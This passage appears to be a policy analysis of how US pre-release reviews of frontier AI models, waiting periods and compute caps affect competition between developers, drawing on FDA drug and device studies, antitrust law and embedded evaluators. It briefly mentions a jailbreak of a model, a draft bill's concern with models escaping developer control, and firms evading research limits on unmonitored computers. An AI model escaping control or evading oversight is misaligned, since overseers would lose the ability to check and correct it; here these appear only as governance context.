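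The signatories predicted harm to competition but named no developer that had lost a customer or missed a launch because it couldn't read the framework. The organisers also overstated the framework's importance a little. Rocco, in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, called it "the only federal check" on models before deployment, which leaves out CAISI's testing.

*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 6 that two Democratic senators had asked officials about the industry's influence on the framework. The White House does not appear to have replied publicly. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in early September to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework and the legal authority behind it. Even if it wins, it might receive only part of the document, because the act lets agencies withhold properly classified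 material.

### Could a voluntary review become a barrier?

On the day Trump signed the June order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre, praised it for rejecting compulsory licences. But his *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) also warned that a process built on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later" and might create a bottleneck that "only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate".

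Stout was right that a voluntary system might not stay voluntary in practice, although officials bypassed the order's review process when they restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models later that month. But so far the restrictions have applied to the incumbents themselves.

The historical precedent Stout cites is also ambiguous. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys officials could obtain, and restricted exports of strong encryption. Stout argued that security rules of this kind can protect established firms before anyone admits it. But large American software companies objected strongly to the export rules, because foreign competitors could sell products with stronger encryption.

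Stout argued in part that models get better at finding software flaws gradually, so no single release adds enough risk to justify a federal review. But UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the advances by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that spring as among the largest the institute had seen on long hacking tasks.

### The burden on the leaders

A review places no burden on developers that don't need one. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three unnamed people familiar with the framework, that it would focus on top American products, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A start-up selling a cheap closed model for customer service would presumably fall below the hacking threshold, and one that publishes its weights would benefit from the reported exemption however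 capable its model was.

Small closed developers near the frontier would be at a disadvantage because they would face the same review as OpenAI with less money and no part in drafting the rules. There seems to be no public case of this yet. Such a firm could escape the review by publishing its weights, but it would then have to compete with anyone else selling access to its model.

The exemption for open-weight models also helps some very large companies. On July 24, eleven days before the White House meeting on the framework, 32 companies and industry groups urged policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reported their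 warning that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems. OpenAI's signature is compatible with its joint proposal with Anthropic that the government cover every highly capable model, because the government can require a test before release without banning open weights.

The signatories argued that open weights increase competition and make customers less dependent on one supplier. The June shutdown gave customers a practical reason to agree, because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone within hours. No one can do that to a model that a bank has downloaded and runs on its own computers. Government restrictions on closed models therefore give open-weight developers a selling point as well as more time.

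### How far behind are the followers?

The value of the exemption depends on how close the exempt models are to closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report, covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gave a similar figure for Chinese models and found them far cheaper to use.

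The gap is wider in hacking, which the June order screens for. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on that index. UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Distance behind the closed leaders |
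|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | Leading open-weight models | 4–7 months |

In UK AISI's newest tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges, though neither completed the institute's hardest range. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after officials restricted Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic had stronger models by then, but anyone could now download a model with comparable skill on these tests without permission from Anthropic or the US government.

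A 30-day delay removes a large share of a short lead. If a closed developer would otherwise be 93 days ahead of Moonshot, and only the closed developer waits, its lead falls by 32%, to 63 days. The same delay would cut a 177-day lead by 17% and a lead of six and a half months by about 15%.

The true loss could be smaller, because competitors that rely on distillation can't collect a leading model's answers until it is on sale. A delay to GPT-6.2 would also delay those competitors. No public figures show how much Moonshot or Z.ai depends on distillation.

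There is no clear sign yet that reviews have helped the followers catch up. UK AISI estimated the hacking gap at 6–10 months through most of 2025 and 4–7 months in July 2026, so most of the narrowing came before the August framework. In December it found the gap broadly unchanged. But the longest known federal restriction lasted 19 days, and an effect of that size could easily go undetected in an estimate with a three-month range.

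### Medical devices: the first firm waits longer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed high-risk medical devices before sale since the 1970s. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) asked whether the first company in a new device category waits longer for approval than those that follow. Stern compared the first device in each category with the second, using approvals from 1977 to 2007 for products such as coronary stents and silicone breast implants.

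The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the first followers, which implies averages of about 28 and 21 months. Stern roughly estimated that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market.

According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the wait was mainly due to confusion about procedure. FDA staff were unsure how to judge the evidence, and companies were unsure what to submit. The newness of the technology explained little of the wait. Stern also looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA later published formal guidance, and found that approval times for subsequent entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

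Smaller companies seemed to let others go first. In a 2014 conference version of the paper, Stern reported that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. The long wait is probably one reason, but companies short of money may also avoid going first because the research costs more.

The AI cases so far resemble the devices Stern studied more than a system that rewards the first entrant, since Anthropic went first and fared worst. A few cases are weak evidence, but Stern's finding on guidance is the best support for the September coalition's complaint. If published instructions shorten reviews for later entrants, developers who weren't invited to read a secret framework miss that benefit.

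Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators*, a second study of devices, compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a lighter class of review with types it had left alone. When devices moved from the strictest class to the middle one, entry by companies that had never submitted a device rose by 600%. Entry by established device companies also rose fivefold, so lighter review didn't help only newcomers. When devices moved from the middle class to the lightest, entry by new companies rose by 72% and entry by established ones didn't change. By analogy, exempting open-weight models should encourage developers to publish weights, though the cost of training would keep the numbers far lower.

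### Drugs: the first firm gets through sooner

Drugs show the opposite pattern. In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Carpenter, Moffitt, Moore and colleagues (2010) studied 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and the agency eventually approved. They used duration analysis, a statistical method, to find what lengthened or shortened the time to approval.

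The later a drug entered its market, the longer it waited. The researchers measured order of entry on a logarithmic scale, on which moving from second place to fourth counts as much as moving from tenth to twentieth. An increase of one standard deviation on that scale was associated with a wait 3.6 months longer.

Much of the pattern was explained by differences between diseases rather than between companies, so the data didn't support the suspicion that established companies had captured the agency. The researchers' preferred explanation is that patients and their doctors press the FDA hard when a disease has no treatment, and that the first drug satisfies many of them, which leaves less pressure to approve the second quickly.

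AI customers are only weakly comparable to those patients. Customers waiting for GPT-6.2 already had GPT-6 Astra, and could buy Claude or Gemini. Security teams that urgently need a better tool for finding flaws come closest, but they can often get it as trusted partners before general release. The pressure that sped up the first drugs therefore probably speeds up the first AI model of a new class less.

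The drug research is more useful as a warning against treating a bias towards big firms as proof of favouritism. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) modelled a regulator that repeatedly decides whether to approve a product now or wait and learn more. Larger firms can do better in this model even if they haven't captured the regulator. In AI, testers' long familiarity with Claude and ChatGPT could give Anthropic and OpenAI a similar advantage. If Google's reviews were shorter than a newcomer's, that alone wouldn't prove favouritism, but the newcomer would still wait longer.

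### What companies pay for a faster review

Drug companies can buy a faster FDA review. The agency gives a priority review voucher to a company that wins approval for a treatment in certain neglected areas, such as rare diseases in children. The company can use the voucher to get a different drug reviewed in about six months instead of ten, or sell the voucher to another company.

Recent prices for priority review vouchers are close together. BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for $200M* reported that Jazz Pharmaceuticals had received the highest price in almost a decade. Cyprium Therapeutics agreed in February 2026 to sell one for $205 million, according to RARE Daily's *Cyprium to Sell PRV for $205 Million* (2026). Rocket Pharmaceuticals sold one for $180 million in April, and Egetis Therapeutics has agreed to a $190 million sale of a voucher it received on September 28. Congress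 had extended the programme through at least 2029 by the time of Rocket's sale, but vouchers were still selling for more than $150 million, according to BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026).

The four voucher sales average about $194 million for four months, or $1.6 million a day. In the earlier example of a 30-day delay, OpenAI lost $205 million in postponed revenue, or $6.8 million a day. The voucher figure is more reliable because companies paid it, while the OpenAI figure depends on an assumption about how much a new model adds to sales. But voucher prices understate what speed is worth to the buyer who values it most, because that buyer only has to outbid the others.

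Priority review vouchers show who would benefit if AI developers could trade places in a queue. The buyer is normally a company with a potentially lucrative drug, and the seller can be a small company that needs cash. Rocket's sale extended its funding into the second quarter of 2028, according to Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*. A small AI developer has nothing comparable to sell, and Google would not have to compensate it if its review moved to the back of the queue because officials were busy with Gemini.

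When officials use their own discretion to grant faster reviews, people question how they chose. The FDA has a separate scheme, run from the commissioner's office, that awards vouchers for faster review to treatments aligned with national health priorities. It put the scheme on hold in November after experts had repeatedly questioned how it chose recipients (Barrie 2026, *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*).

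### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Any company, foreign or domestic, needs the FDA's permission to sell a high-risk medical device in the United States, whereas Moonshot can put a model's weights online without US government permission. The drug and device studies compare companies that all face some form of review, so they provide little evidence about competition between a reviewed developer and an exempt one. Rogers comes closest to that comparison, but even the least regulated devices face federal rules that downloadable models don't.

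A 30-day AI review is much shorter than the extra 7.2 months in Stern's study, but it could take a larger share of a developer's lead. The 7.2 months took 16 to 21% of the time that a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself, and 30 days would take 32% of a 93-day lead over Kimi. However, a device company that loses those months may not release another product for years, while OpenAI can release another model within weeks.

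FDA reviewers mostly judge evidence that companies have gathered in trials. CAISI and the NSA run their own tests, so a small AI developer avoids one of the largest expenses a small drug company faces. The fixed cost of an AI review is therefore lower than the medical studies would suggest, and access to the testers' time matters more.

Stern and Carpenter could detect unequal waits because they had decades of records of when each product entered and left review. The US government has published no such dates for AI models, so researchers can't repeat either study on AI developers, even if officials have already reviewed enough models to make it worthwhile.

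## Would equal, compulsory reviews remove the advantage?

Compulsory reviews with uniform rules would leave officials much less freedom to favor one firm, but they would still burden firms unequally. A 30-day review delays a developer that is ready to launch more than one with weeks of its own testing left. A temporary ban on using a new model for research would most slow the firm whose model speeds up research most. A rule has to produce equal effective delays to leave the lead between two developers unchanged, and none of the main proposals guarantees that.

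### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or private organisations they license would test it, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use, especially if a model reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.

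Compulsory testing would remove the reward for refusing a review, because no firm could skip the review and take customers from a rival that was waiting for its own to finish. But the test could still take 10 days at one firm and 25 at another.

The power to block leaves more room for unequal treatment. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland (2026) supports the power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing AI risks is still immature. Two officials could reach different decisions about Claude and Gemini even if both models had the same test results.

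Capability thresholds would also tend to shorten the leader's lead. The first firm to reach a threshold has to work out which safeguards will satisfy officials, and its rivals can then copy them, much as later makers of medical devices got through review faster than pioneers. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei prefers thresholds to limits on computing power because they reward developers for making models safer. Thresholds would therefore favour whichever firm is best at safety work, which may be a good thing, though Anthropic presumably expects to be that firm.

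### Why 90 days isn't the same for everyone

Amodei's waiting period restricts research, so a developer could sell a new model while still barred from using it to build the next one. A pre-release review instead delays customers' access, and the developer may be free to use the model in the meantime.

The research lost equals the newest model's speed-up over the older models multiplied by the length of the wait. The table gives this loss in days of work at the old pace.

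| Research speed-up from the newest model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 days | 6 days | 9 days |
| 25% | 3.5 days | 15 days | 22.5 days |
| 50% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

If firm A's newest model would speed up its research by 50% and firm B's by 10%, A loses 45 days of work during a 90-day wait and B loses only nine. A's lead on the next model shrinks by roughly 36 days, even though the law treats both firms the same.

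An equal wait can also affect firms differently if they release models at different rates. Suppose A finishes a new model every 60 days and B every 180. Under a 90-day wait, A never does research with its newest model, because it always finishes another before the wait ends. B can use its newest model for half of each 180-day cycle. At both firms, the wait makes the models that researchers use 90 days older than they would otherwise be. This sets A back more only if its models improve faster, which may well be true of a firm that releases more often.

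The result could depend entirely on how the rule defines a much stronger model. If the wait applied only to models more than 5% better than the one before, a developer could make five 4% improvements in a row and end up with a model about 22% better without ever having to wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) includes a definition that would prevent this by limiting researchers to models no more capable than those the firm had trained a fixed number of months earlier.

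A rule that covered only models advancing the whole industry's frontier would be worse for the leader. If A is 20 days ahead and has to wait 60, while B's equally good model is exempt because it only catches up, B can use its model for research 40 days before A can. Elifland and romeo distinguish waits that apply only inside the developer from uniform ones that also apply to outside users. If the wait applied only inside A, B might also buy access to A's model and use it straight away, although developers' commercial terms usually forbid customers from using it to build competing models. A uniform wait would prevent this, but A would lose sales.

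Anthropic has voluntarily started a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to improve future models' capabilities, according to the pledge quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Staff can still use the model for other work, including safety research. Lifland's modelling suggests that a 14-day wait on every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months, though both estimates are midpoints of very wide ranges.

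An equal rule would favour the firm most willing to cheat unless compliance were checked, which would be hard to do. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues that a firm could break almost any limit on research by using computers that nobody monitors. The group wants companies to report how they use their computing power and auditors to verify the reports.

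In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, perhaps at 15%, instead of imposing a waiting period. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The cap would also affect developers unequally. A developer spending 64% of its computing power on this research would have to cut it by more than three-quarters, while one spending 30% would have to cut it by half. A company with twice as many chips could still do twice as much research under the same cap, which would probably favor Google.

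### The bills in Congress

Anthropic had circulated a more modest draft bill before Amodei's essay, and Politico published it on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide whether to block a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

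The reported terms include no routine wait before release, so the draft would leave most leads unchanged. The draft might also have prevented the June shutdown. The Commerce Department would have struggled to prove that a jailbreak of Fable 5 posed an imminent billion-dollar risk if, as Anthropic reported, other models on sale could find the same flaws. In that case Anthropic would have kept its model on the market, but OpenAI would have had the same protection two weeks later.

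Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If developers could also choose their evaluators, a firm might pick a lenient one, and two equally risky models could get different verdicts.

Safety advocates disliked the draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) said it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. He called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft. Amodei took a tougher line in his November essay. He now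 wanted an agency able to stop even a training run, and a federal law that would let states set stricter rules in most areas, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state laws.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further, outlawing superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A pause would affect firms differently even though it applied to all of them. If firm A had just launched a model and firm B was 20 days from launching one as good, A would keep its lead for as long as the pause lasted.

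None of these proposals looks close to becoming law. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies, rather than Congress, were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill, but the bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

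### Deadlines, criteria and courts

Some smaller reforms would do more to protect a lead. In the earlier example, a firm had 20 days of its own work left, and the unpredictable review delayed it by either zero or 30 days. If officials had to finish within 30 days, the delay would be either zero or 10 days, and the largest gap they could create between two such firms would fall from 30 days to 10.

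US merger law shows how firm a deadline for reviewing AI models would need to be. Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days before going ahead. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, or they can sue. Companies sometimes withdraw and refile their notice to give officials more time, and an AI developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the government might agree to similar extensions. The review deadline would also be useless if a model stayed blocked whenever the testers were late.

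Published criteria would help developers prepare and make uneven treatment easier to spot. The Federation of American Scientists proposes them for choosing trusted partners, but they could also cover the tests themselves. Officials could publish the types of ability they measure and the safeguards they expect while keeping the questions secret.

The Center for American Progress wants court review, but it would often come too late to restore a lead, since the June restrictions lasted only 19 and 13 days. Officials might still be less likely to treat similar models differently if they knew they could have to explain their decisions to a judge.

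Disclosure would be the easiest of these reforms. If the government published the dates when each model entered and left review, anyone could compare how long the reviews took. Officials could withhold the dates until after each model's release to avoid revealing the company's launch plans.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that a big laboratory can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, especially if it sells a single family of models, but the many companies making small custom models can't. If each assessment cost $100,000, a firm with one model would barely notice the expense, while a firm that had built 200 models for different clients would owe $20 million.

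Amodei's rules concern frontier models, and most custom models are nowhere near the frontier. How many custom models the rules would leave out depends on how the law defines "frontier." Anthropic's October draft would count models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks objected that this threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because computing gets cheaper. If the price of that much training halved three times, a $50 million run would cost about $6 million.

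Lawmakers could avoid this by raising the threshold over time or by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, one of the state laws that Amodei wants to strengthen, already applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But an exemption would reduce safety. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and strip of their guardrails. If lawmakers covered those models too, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

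Other critics want regulation but don't trust the companies to design it. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026) warned in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A leading firm can gain from a general slowdown because its rivals have less chance to overtake it, and it can also support rules it already follows.

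Amodei acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that his support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture. But some of his proposals would hurt Anthropic. He opposes any legal shield for companies that comply with AI rules, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A wealthy developer has more to lose from lawsuits than a start-up does. Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. So self-interest doesn't explain the whole plan, though it may explain some details, such as the preference for thresholds that reward safety work.

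In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, without waiting for permission. But a firm that waits alone can lose customers and research time to one that doesn't. This fits Anthropic's decision to recommend a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopt only 14 itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to investors' pressure to keep pace. OpenAI's November 30 essay also called for shared limits, but Parekh notes that it named no waiting period or enforcer.

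### Would it help China?

The main political objection is that any compulsory approval would slow American firms while Chinese ones kept going. This objection has some merit. Lifland's modelling suggests that a 60-to-90-day research wait would set American developers back by two months. That would use up about two-thirds of their 93-day lead over Moonshot's Kimi, assuming Moonshot lost no time.

Moonshot would probably lose some of the advantage, because it would have weaker American models to imitate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would also have less advanced methods to steal.

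*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American advantage lies mainly in having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, extra chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. On this view, a few months' delay matters less than keeping controls on chip exports, which Amodei also supports. The argument is weaker for a rule such as the 15% cap, which would stop American firms from using much of that computing power for research.

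Lifland is less optimistic and thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he wants a deal with China. A delay of weeks would satisfy neither him nor those who oppose any delay.

### If rivals agree among themselves

A company can lawfully delay its own model, but an agreement between competitors to delay theirs is much riskier because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering endangered the public.

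Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI. Altman had endorsed Amodei's September proposal within hours, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed its general direction. But courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements, and the companies kept releasing models that autumn. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

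Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Saunders reports that a bill to provide antitrust relief already exists in Congress. However, the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

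Guidance could separate useful cooperation from collusion. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law. In a similar statement, the agencies could tell Google and OpenAI that they may exchange details of a jailbreak but not their launch dates. An exemption might let them discuss both. However, guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

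A compulsory wait would avoid most of this problem, because each firm would be obeying a statute instead of an agreement with its rivals. Companies can also lawfully lobby together for such a statute.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators can do some of the reviewing without a law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

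These arrangements cause little delay because evaluators can work while the developer is still building and testing a model. Evaluators can also examine how a company uses a model internally, which a test shortly before launch can miss. The Straits Times reported that METR has already published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Customers and competitors learned more about Anthropic from this finding than from most government tests.

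Private evaluators can't replace the government's classified knowledge of weapons, and they can't stop a release. Anthropic compared its evaluators to examiners who work inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replied that bank examiners have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator such as METR can publish a worrying report, but Anthropic decides how to respond and could presumably end the arrangement.

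Embedded evaluators could give some firms a new advantage. If officials accepted METR's work in place of some of their own tests, Anthropic and OpenAI might get shorter reviews than Google, Microsoft or xAI. A law requiring such evaluators at every firm, as Amodei proposes, would remove that advantage if METR and similar groups could hire enough people to serve all five.
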